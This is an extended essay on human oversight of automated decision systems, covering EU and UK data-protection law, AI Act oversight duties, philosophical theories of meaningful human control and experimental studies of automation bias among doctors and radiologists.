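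The Court of Justice dealt with a different way around Article 22. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. This left her without a full explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, said it had not made the decision.

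The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The judges reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would create a gap in legal protection and a risk that businesses would circumvent Article 22. So a refusal is not necessarily a human decision just because a bank employee signs it.

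The test is how much the score influences the outcome, not how well anyone reviewed it. If a conscientious banker reads every file and usually agrees with a very accurate score, her refusals will follow the score almost as closely as if she had read nothing. The judgment leaves room to argue that she does not "draw strongly" on the score if she reaches her own conclusion first, but a refused applicant has no easy way to find out whether she did. The case also concerned a separate agency and bank, and the judges stressed that three parties were involved. The same reasoning may apply to an office that both runs the system and employs the caseworkers, but the judges did not decide that case.

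Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought the question of token human review to court in Amsterdam. Uber used software to detect possible fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* (2021), a summary of the first ruling on the deactivation of drivers' accounts, reports that Uber closed an account only after two members of its risk team agreed. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) records that drivers learned of the deactivation from a notice accusing them of fraud. The lower court accepted the team's review as human involvement, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act", as Turner (2023) reports, and treated the decisions as solely automated. The involvement of two people made no difference because the court looked at what their review amounted to.

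The appeal court ruled in three linked cases. These also covered how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set prices in advance, and a "fraud probability score" mentioned in WageIndicator's summary of the Ola case. The court granted most of the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). It also refused to let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold relevant explanations, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

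The drivers had asked for information in these proceedings, so winning did not by itself restore anyone's account. They did not get the information straight away either. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. A newer collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV and Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates trips with no human involvement. If so, there would be no need to argue about whether human review was only a token step, though Uber could still try to rely on one of the exceptions.

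The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act is clearer than the European text, but it also permits many more decisions without any human involvement, provided that the person affected can find out about the decision, make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data, such as health information. British organisations therefore have less need to involve a person as a formality, because the law more often allows them to decide without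 one.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 has achieved none of its aims, from accurate decisions to the protection of dignity. Unlike Huq, he wants to keep human agency as the goal and to involve people before, in, after and above the loop. In the benefits office, that could mean involving claimants' representatives when the office chooses how to compare incomes, giving the cleaner a proper appeal, and having someone watch for patterns of error that no single caseworker can see.

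### What the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly restricts decisions that nobody oversees. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. It divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 concerns the design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

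- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second person helps only if both people really check, as the Amsterdam case illustrates.

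Article 26 concerns the workplace and requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It comes much closer than Article 22 to satisfying the moral arguments, because it addresses the overseer's position as well as whether there is an overseer. Under Article 26, the benefits office could not assign oversight to a temp who is not allowed to reject anything.

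It leaves much open, however. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, though a court might treat enough time as part of the necessary support. An overseer can also have the power to override a recommendation without having good grounds to do so, and can be aware of automation bias and still suffer from it. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody has said exactly how companies should comply, or how anyone will enforce the requirement.

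The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts. Until December 2027, a caseworker in an EU benefits office cannot rely on Article 26 to demand training, authority or support, and a claimant who suspects that nobody really looked at her case will have to argue that the decision was "solely" automated.

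## When is an overseer's control real?

A benefits office could satisfy Article 26 on paper while its caseworker kept approving recommendations without reading them. Telling real from nominal control requires a test, and the best-known one comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners and many governments agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant.

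Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define when human control is meaningful. They first argue that being in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on affects what happens, but she has too little information and too few options to control it. Someone who acts deliberately also lacks control if she doesn't know what the machine can do.

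### Guidance control

Their theory adapts an older one about moral responsibility. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it, which has two parts.

The first is that the process leading to her action must respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, she would recognise it and act on it, at least in a wide enough range of circumstances. A man with agoraphobia who sees somebody in trouble outside may recognise that he ought to help, but be unable to act on that reason because his phobia keeps him in the house.

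The second condition is that the process must be her own, which means she has taken responsibility for it. She has to see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but somebody else has determined how. By contrast, a person who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has chosen to rely on it and is responsible for the result.

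Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, so they think people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes. Their view suits a theory of machines because it allows a person to control an outcome through a machine, provided that the whole process responds to reasons and somebody takes responsibility for it. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, it might disappear whenever someone handed a decision to software.

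A caseworker who approves every recommendation unread fails the first part, because she would have clicked "approve" whatever the payslips showed. She may well pass the second, because she knows that her clicks stop people's payments and has chosen to rely on the system, much as the other person relied on the coin. But it would be harsh to say she chose this if her workload left her no other way to get through the queue.

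### Tracking: does the system respond to the right reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the first part of guidance control into a condition they call tracking. The condition requires a decision-making system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software stands between the people and the result. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the "system" includes the people, rules and working arrangements around the software.

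The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain stops a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between them, which Federer won. A man who thinks he is watching the live match sees Federer serve for the match, turns off the television, and concludes that Federer has won. Play resumes later and Federer wins. The man's belief is reasonable and turns out to be true, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so he didn't know it.

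A machine can be right in the same unreliable way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

In the benefits office, the date of the cleaner's wages corresponds to the snow. Had her employer paid her on the usual day, the software would have recommended "continue", although she was equally entitled to her allowance either way. The software therefore doesn't track entitlement in cases like hers, even if it gets most cases right. The office still might, if the caseworker would reliably notice early wages. If the caseworker saves the payment only by hitting the wrong button, the cleaner has been as lucky as the man watching tennis. Tracking depends on how the office would behave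 across a range of cases, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be.

The two philosophers deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. It may track those of the designers or legislators instead of the operator's, and those reasons may be bad. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, because he wants the military advantage. The weapon does what he wants, so it is under meaningful human control and he is to blame for the attack. Likewise, a minister who wanted to cut spending could order the monthly comparison of incomes knowing that some people would lose rent support they were entitled to. Whether the system should track the minister's reasons or those in the housing rules is a question of values, as the philosophers acknowledge.

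It also follows that the caseworker may have no control even when the system is under meaningful human control. If the software tracked the legislators' reasons well enough, the office could remove her, or keep her as a formality, and still meet the condition. This is the right result for an airbag, since nobody wants the driver to have to approve its deployment. But it means that a system can meet the tracking condition even if the overseer's reasons don't govern the outcome, as long as someone's do.

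### Tracing: can anyone answer for the outcome?

The second condition, tracing, develops the idea of taking responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. With a machine, responsibility may trace back to a different person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

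One person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the engineer who built the office's software knows it makes mistakes when wages are paid early, but assumes caseworkers will catch them. The caseworker knows she is responsible for her decisions, but assumes the software takes pay dates into account. Each meets only one of tracing's requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. Writing "responsible for all decisions" into the caseworker's contract would not close it, because she would still believe something false about the software. The head of the office could close it by finding out how the comparison works and accepting responsibility for the results.

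Users also have some duty to find out. A pilot should check before take-off whether the plane's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He can't inspect everything, so designers have to make the check reasonably easy. On her first day, the caseworker could ask how the software compares incomes and what "high confidence" means. If nobody can tell her, much of the responsibility for the cleaner's rent shifts to whoever built or bought the system.

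How much the caseworker must understand is less clear. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant called April because an accredited system recommended it. Unknown to him, the system is biased against Black women, and it gives no reasons. On the analysis Kozlovski presents, Herbert isn't to blame, because he couldn't have known about the bias. But he can't explain the rejection and it doesn't reflect his values, so he is only passing on the system's decision. The caseworker is better placed than Herbert because her screen shows that two incomes don't match and the payslips are in the archive, so she has less of an excuse for not looking.

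### Four conditions for the overseer herself

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

An overseer has causal power when her actions can make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default. The caseworker has causal power under the office's rules, but would lose it if a manager routinely reversed her rejections.

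Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. The caseworker can get this knowledge from the archive, but she doesn't have it when the recommendation appears. Sterz and colleagues point out that a machine's verdict can act as an anchor, so people notice mainly the evidence that fits it. If she sees "stop, high confidence" first, the double wages may look like confirmation. One remedy they mention is to show her the recommendation only after she has formed her own view.

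Self-control means an overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. A worker who hits a stop button by reflex still has self-control. Someone who is exhausted or drunk may not, nor may someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that current rules assume people already have the reflective capacity that oversight requires, when schools and employers would have to develop it. Their argument is purely conceptual, but it fits the office, where training someone to use the software would not teach her to stop and think at the hundredth case.

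An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the power, knowledge and self-control to correct the system, but use them to reject Black applicants it ranked highly. More ordinary failures include overriding recommendations to feel needed, or not caring. Having to justify decisions may make an overseer check more carefully, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a bad recommendation through. The benefits office has almost the same rule: the caseworker must write down a reason for rejecting but not for approving.

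Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a responsible one who also means well. This distinguishes two people whom an employer might treat alike after a scandal. The racist admissions officer was ineffective but fully responsible. A conscientious caseworker who could not get at the evidence was also ineffective, but blaming her would be unfair because responsibility requires that access.

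Oversight can be more or less effective. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" power and knowledge vague, because overseeing a factory robot makes different demands from overseeing an admissions tool. The drawback is that an organisation can declare its own arrangements sufficient.

### From conditions to things an office can check

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and lists the conditions each depends on.

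To monitor a system, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice the clues in it and interpret them correctly. In the cleaner's case, the payslips might be missing from the archive, or the caseworker might open them and overlook the date. Or she might notice the date but take the second payment as evidence of a second job. A better screen could help her notice the date, but she would still need to know how employers run a payroll to interpret the payment correctly.

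Intervention needs a capable overseer and a feasible action. A capable overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation correctly, and coordinates with anyone who shares the task. Whether an action is feasible depends on its effort, cost and risk, how often it is needed, and the policies that apply to it. If rejecting a recommendation took an hour of paperwork, the caseworker could find it unworkable to do so every time she should, even with full authority to reject.

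Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from those who monitor the system over time and those who enforce the rules. The software will make the same mistake next December unless the caseworker's rejection reaches someone who can change how it compares incomes.

They tried out their framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role revealed that responsibility might get lost between two official overseers. This suggests the template can expose bad arrangements before anyone is harmed, but filling it in doesn't show that the resulting oversight catches more errors.

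### What time, information and authority leave out

Critics of nominal control usually say that overseers lack time, information or authority. The longer accounts include all three, along with several other things that an overseer could lack even with plenty of time, information and authority.

| What the overseer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
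| Time | Supports epistemic access and causal power | Feasible intervention | Minutes to open the archive |
| Information | Epistemic access | Available information | The two payslips |
| Authority | Causal power | Capability | A rejection that her manager lets stand |
| Skill | Supports epistemic access | Detection, interpretation, capability | Telling early wages from a second job |
| Attention | Self-control | Detection | Still reading at the hundredth case |
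| Motivation | Fitting intentions | Willingness | Wanting to find the mistakes |
| An action that works | Causal power | Feasible intervention | A correction before the rent is due |

The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. An overseer may have the authority to reverse a decision when it is too late to help, for example after the cleaner's landlord has evicted her. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports a similar list by medical researchers, van de Sande and colleagues, who require epistemic capacity, "cognitive space", decisional authority and effective opportunities to intervene. The first three are close to information, time and authority, and the fourth is close to the last row.

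Motivation is harder to supply than the rest because an employer can't simply give it to overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests designing the job so that overseers find it satisfying and their contribution meaningful. It also notes that design may not stop people who have bad intentions or conflicting interests.

The short list also leaves out everyone except the overseer. Even when the caseworker has enough time and everything else she needs, the tracing condition can fail if nobody higher up understands the software and accepts responsibility for it.

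### When do overrides reduce errors?

The number of times an overseer overrides a system is not enough to show that her control is real. Frequent overrides may suggest that she is thinking, but the count mixes her corrections with her mistakes. Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to detecting a signal in noise, where a person can miss a real signal or react to a false one. An overseer can likewise approve a wrong recommendation or reject a right one.

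A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose that every case has one right answer and that the only options are "stop" and "continue", so overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong ones that the overseer overrides, and *b* the share of right ones that she overrides. She corrects a share *a·e* of all cases and spoils a share *b·(1−e)*, so her overrides reduce errors only if

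*a·e > b·(1−e)*

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% of them are wrong (*e*). The overseer corrects 30% of the 100 errors (*a*), but she also overrides 5% of the 900 right recommendations (*b*). She removes 30 errors and adds 45, so the office ends up with 115 errors instead of 100. Her 75 overrides might look like vigilance in an annual report, but another overseer could also override 75 recommendations, all of them wrong, and leave only 25 errors.

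The more accurate the system, the harder it is for an overseer to improve on it. If the error rate *e* is 1%, the share of errors she overrides (*a*) must be more than 99 times the share of right recommendations she overrides (*b*). In 1,000 cases, the system makes 10 errors and 990 right recommendations. An overseer who catches 30% of the errors corrects three, so she adds more errors than she removes if she overrides more than three right recommendations. Even if she catches all ten errors, she increases the total by overriding more than ten right recommendations. An overseer who overrides at random, so that *a* equals *b*, reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

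The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the first overseer's 30 corrections all saved people from wrongly losing their rent money, and her 45 new errors all let payments continue for another month when they should have stopped, a humane office might prefer her 115 errors to the original 100. The office has to judge which mistakes matter more, because the error count doesn't measure that.

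Using the formula also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that hospitals monitor how often clinicians follow erroneous advice, as well as how often they override it. Experimenters can measure this with cases whose answers they know, but a benefits office would first have to find the wrong recommendations.

### Why accuracy is not agency

The overseer whose overrides raised the number of errors from 100 to 115 was six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. She was clearly responding to something in the cases, and her decisions changed what happened to people. If she made them by weighing the evidence, her control was real, even though the office would have made fewer mistakes without her. A colleague who approved every recommendation from a system that was right 99% of the time would have a far better record but only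 nominal control.

An overseer can judge freely and still be wrong. Suppose the caseworker reads the cleaner's payslips, phones the employer, misunderstands the answer, and stops the payment because she believes the cleaner has a second job. She has made a bad decision, but it is her own. She can also agree with the machine for her own reasons. If she checks another claimant's file, finds that he really has moved away, and approves the machine's recommendation to stop his payment, she exercises as much agency as if she had rejected it.

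Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by how well it reduces risk. They say human autonomy could be the objective instead, and they see no inherent conflict between the two. They may be right in principle, but the numbers above show that the two can diverge in practice. The overseer who misunderstood the phone call still had agency, but she was ineffective in that case because she lacked the knowledge their test requires.

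Some decisions have no agreed right answer for an overseer to find. Kozlovski draws on Joseph Raz's example of someone who must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. Ruth Chang, a philosopher, holds that in such cases people can commit themselves to one option and thereby give themselves a reason to prefer it, which is how they shape their own lives. Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for tracking, because a system can respond to every relevant reason without those reasons settling what it should do. If it recommends one option anyway, either somebody's choice about how to weigh the reasons is built into it or the recommendation is arbitrary.

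The benefits office faces such a decision whenever it looks into conflicting income records. Stopping the payment during the inquiry protects public money, while continuing it protects the tenant. The office can't put a value on *e*, because people who agree on all the facts may disagree about which course is wrong. But Chang's account of personal choice doesn't transfer easily to an official. The clarinettist's commitment shapes her own life, whereas a caseworker who committed herself to strictness would be shaping the cleaner's. There is a good case for legislators or the head of the office setting the general policy in public and leaving the caseworker to judge what is unusual about a particular claimant.

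### Which criticisms are about which?

Some criticisms of human oversight concern accuracy. Critics say that overseers miss the machine's errors, introduce their own, or do worse with the machine than it would alone. Huq, for example, gives evidence that probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. Better training or a better screen might answer these criticisms, but so might removing the overseer.

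Other criticisms concern agency. They object that an official's judgement makes no difference when her employer hides the evidence from her, ignores her when she rejects the software's output, or has her sign reasons she had no chance to test. More accurate software would not fix this, but would make her lack of control less harmful and probably harder to notice.

Automation bias can raise both problems. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. A caseworker who has studied the system's record and decides to check only the unusual cases will miss some errors, but she has a reason for relying on it. If nothing bad happens for months, she may slide into what psychologists call "learned carelessness" and stop asking whether a case is unusual. She would then miss more errors and no longer be exercising judgement.

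Fixing either problem for the overseer still leaves the cleaner dependent on her. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, which discusses what patients should be able to demand, argues that "information is not agency, and consent is not contestability". A patient's right to refuse AI means little unless there is a reasonable alternative, and the cleaner has no other benefits office to go to. A caseworker could meet every condition above and still misread the payslips. Unless the cleaner can challenge the decision before her rent is due, she can only hope the caseworker reads them correctly.

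## Can overseers tell when the system is wrong?

A caseworker with plenty of time, the full file and a sympathetic manager still has to notice that a recommendation is wrong. Experimenters measure how often people notice errors by planting them in the recommendations. Many have studied doctors, because medical cases often have a known right answer, such as whether the patient in a scan turned out to have cancer.

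### A system that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what appeared to be an AI system. The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had actually set the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten recommendations were right, then six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In that last block, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which should have made people suspicious.

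The participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. Afterwards, only six mentioned that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so each correct answer there was an override. The participants still rejected more than half of the errors, but most of them didn't recognise the errors as a pattern. An overseer may therefore be fairly good at correcting single outputs and still fail to report that the system has broken down. In the first block, the system was right nine times in ten and the participants did worse than it did, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong ones.

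A rough calculation suggests why the decline was hard to see. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She disagrees with the system whenever exactly one of them is right. On average, that happens in 3 cases out of 10 if the system is right 90% of the time, 4.5 if it is right 60% of the time, and 5 if it is right 50% of the time. She could easily attribute one or two extra disagreements in ten cases to a run of difficult recordings, especially as the task gave no feedback on which answers were right. Most people missed the decline even in the last block, where 7.5 disagreements in 10 cases would seem hard to overlook.

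The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. But half of the participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, and those initial answers did not get worse. A bigger worry is that the system's reliability fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Schlicker and colleagues note that real malfunctions may be subtler or may come and go, which would presumably make them even harder to notice. They suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a failing system because they can monitor many cases at once.

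### Experience and training

More experienced overseers are better at spotting a system's errors, but still not reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

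| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was good, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might miss the effect of experience. Experience mattered when the advice was bad, but even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of the ratings wrong. Since every scan came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have misread without help.

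A smaller study published in July 2026 does have that baseline. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her team had ten readers assess mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases. Of the cancers the tool missed, a typical reader detected 71% when unaided and 39% when using the tool.

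False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear in 39% of cases, compared with 21% without the tool. The tool attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have called the woman back. On one healthy scan with marks scored at 35% or less, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the tool, but only two did with it.

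This suggests that an overseer can check and dismiss a mark, but has little reason to look closely at places the system hasn't marked. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this, though the difference is small. Readers fixed their gaze on the missed cancers 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. The study had only ten readers, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so we can't infer much from these figures about how often such errors happen in a clinic. But the pattern would matter in a benefits office. When the software shows a wrong "stop", the caseworker can at least see that two incomes don't match and look them up. If the software missed a claimant's change of address, nothing on the caseworker's screen would prompt her to look for the letter.

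Teaching people about AI is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors had access to sound recommendations, and the other half to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

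Assessors scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the three cases without errors were unaffected, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors. Flawed advice therefore lowered scores even after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course.

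### What if the evidence contradicts the machine?

Perhaps these doctors failed because nobody told them when they were wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors immediate feedback on every decision, which few overseers get.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI label described each patient as highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels were uninformative, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever the label. On a scale from 0 to 100, the right rating for the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

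The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The second rating was almost exactly right, possibly because the doctors left more of that group untreated. A doctor who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, which is too few to learn how patients do without the drug, while one who treats 56% leaves about 13. By acting on the label, the doctors lost much of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong.

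But scarce evidence can't be the whole explanation. People also tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right rating was zero. This time the doctors left about 19 of the 30 "slightly sensitive" patients untreated, which was plenty for a comparison, yet they rated the drug at 47 for that group and 68 for the other.

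In fairness, the doctors had no reason to suspect the labels. The instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the system, and doctors are normally right to assume that someone has. Real doctors would also know the patient's history and could do more than give or withhold one drug. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. But even if the doctors' trust was reasonable, 44% of the patients wrongly labelled "slightly sensitive" in the first experiment went without a drug that worked.

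### Deference to machines, or ordinary bad advice?

Zwaan and colleagues object that some of these results show the effect of wrong information from any source, not a special deference to machines. A doctor who relied on a mistaken laboratory report or a colleague's confused note would also make more mistakes, but that would not be automation bias. The objection applies to the Pakistani trial and the 2023 mammogram experiment because both compared right advice with wrong advice. They would have found a gap even if their participants trusted machines no more than other sources.

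To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to give everyone the same cases and identically worded advice, but tell a random half that the advice came from an AI system and the other half that it came from a human colleague. Both sources should be described as equally accurate, because otherwise people might just be trusting the better adviser. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 points in the AI group and 20 points in the colleague group, then 10 points are due to people believing the advice came from an AI. If accuracy falls by 30 points in both groups, Zwaan and colleagues are right. A third group given no advice would show whether wrong advice makes people less accurate than they would be alone.

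The available evidence gives the objection some support. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues ran an earlier version of their experiments with members of the public, without explicitly saying that the labels came from AI, and the participants made the same mistakes. In the first of the newer experiments, doctors who liked AI or thought the system reliable did not follow the labels significantly more than other doctors, as one would expect if the word "AI" mattered little. Neither result is decisive, because the two studies used different people and a sample of 105 may be too small to reveal a modest effect.

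Even if the objection is right, human oversight still has a problem, because the cleaner loses her rent money whether the caseworker trusted the system for being a machine or for seeming reliable. But the reason for that trust affects which remedies look promising. Teaching people about machines might help if they defer to machines in particular. If they defer to any adviser who seems reliable, a second human reviewer who can see the first one's verdict may go along with it for the same reason. An office that added such a reviewer would double its staff costs and might catch few extra errors.

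### Do explanations expose mistakes?

Many designers hope to solve the problem by having the system explain its outputs. If an image classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and highlights the snow as the basis for that label, the user can see that she shouldn't trust it. In principle, an explanation lets an overseer reject a recommendation made for a bad reason without redoing the whole task.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 457 clinicians. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that advice from a systematically biased AI lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* mentions some improvement with explanations, but it was not statistically significant, so a small benefit remains possible.

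Explanations also seem to add little when the system is useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a picture showing which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the explanation was not statistically significant.

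Some studies report that explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept everything would also have done well. To show that explanations help people oversee a system, researchers need to include wrong recommendations and find that people reject more of those without rejecting more of the right ones. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, describe the research on explanations as mixed, with some studies finding that they increase over-reliance.

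The benefits office illustrates one way this could happen. The explanation on the caseworker's screen, "declared income does not match employer record", is true, but the caseworker needs to know why the figures don't match. Because the explanation is true, it may make the recommendation more convincing even though it leaves out the reason for the mismatch.

### Does it help to judge first?

Sterz and colleagues propose countering anchoring by letting the overseer make her own judgement before she sees the recommendation. A disagreement should then prompt her to look again. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

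Judging before seeing the advice showed no benefit in the heart-sound experiment. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. In the last block, this group got 52% right, while those who saw the advice from the start got 65%. With 24 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. In the last three blocks, the judge-first group's final answers were also worse than their first answers. The advice in the last block was always wrong, so everyone who switched to agree with it there gave up a correct answer.

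As the system got worse, the participants in this group became less sure of their own first answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues found that the participants' confidence fell before their trust in the system did. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements with the system as evidence that they were wrong themselves.

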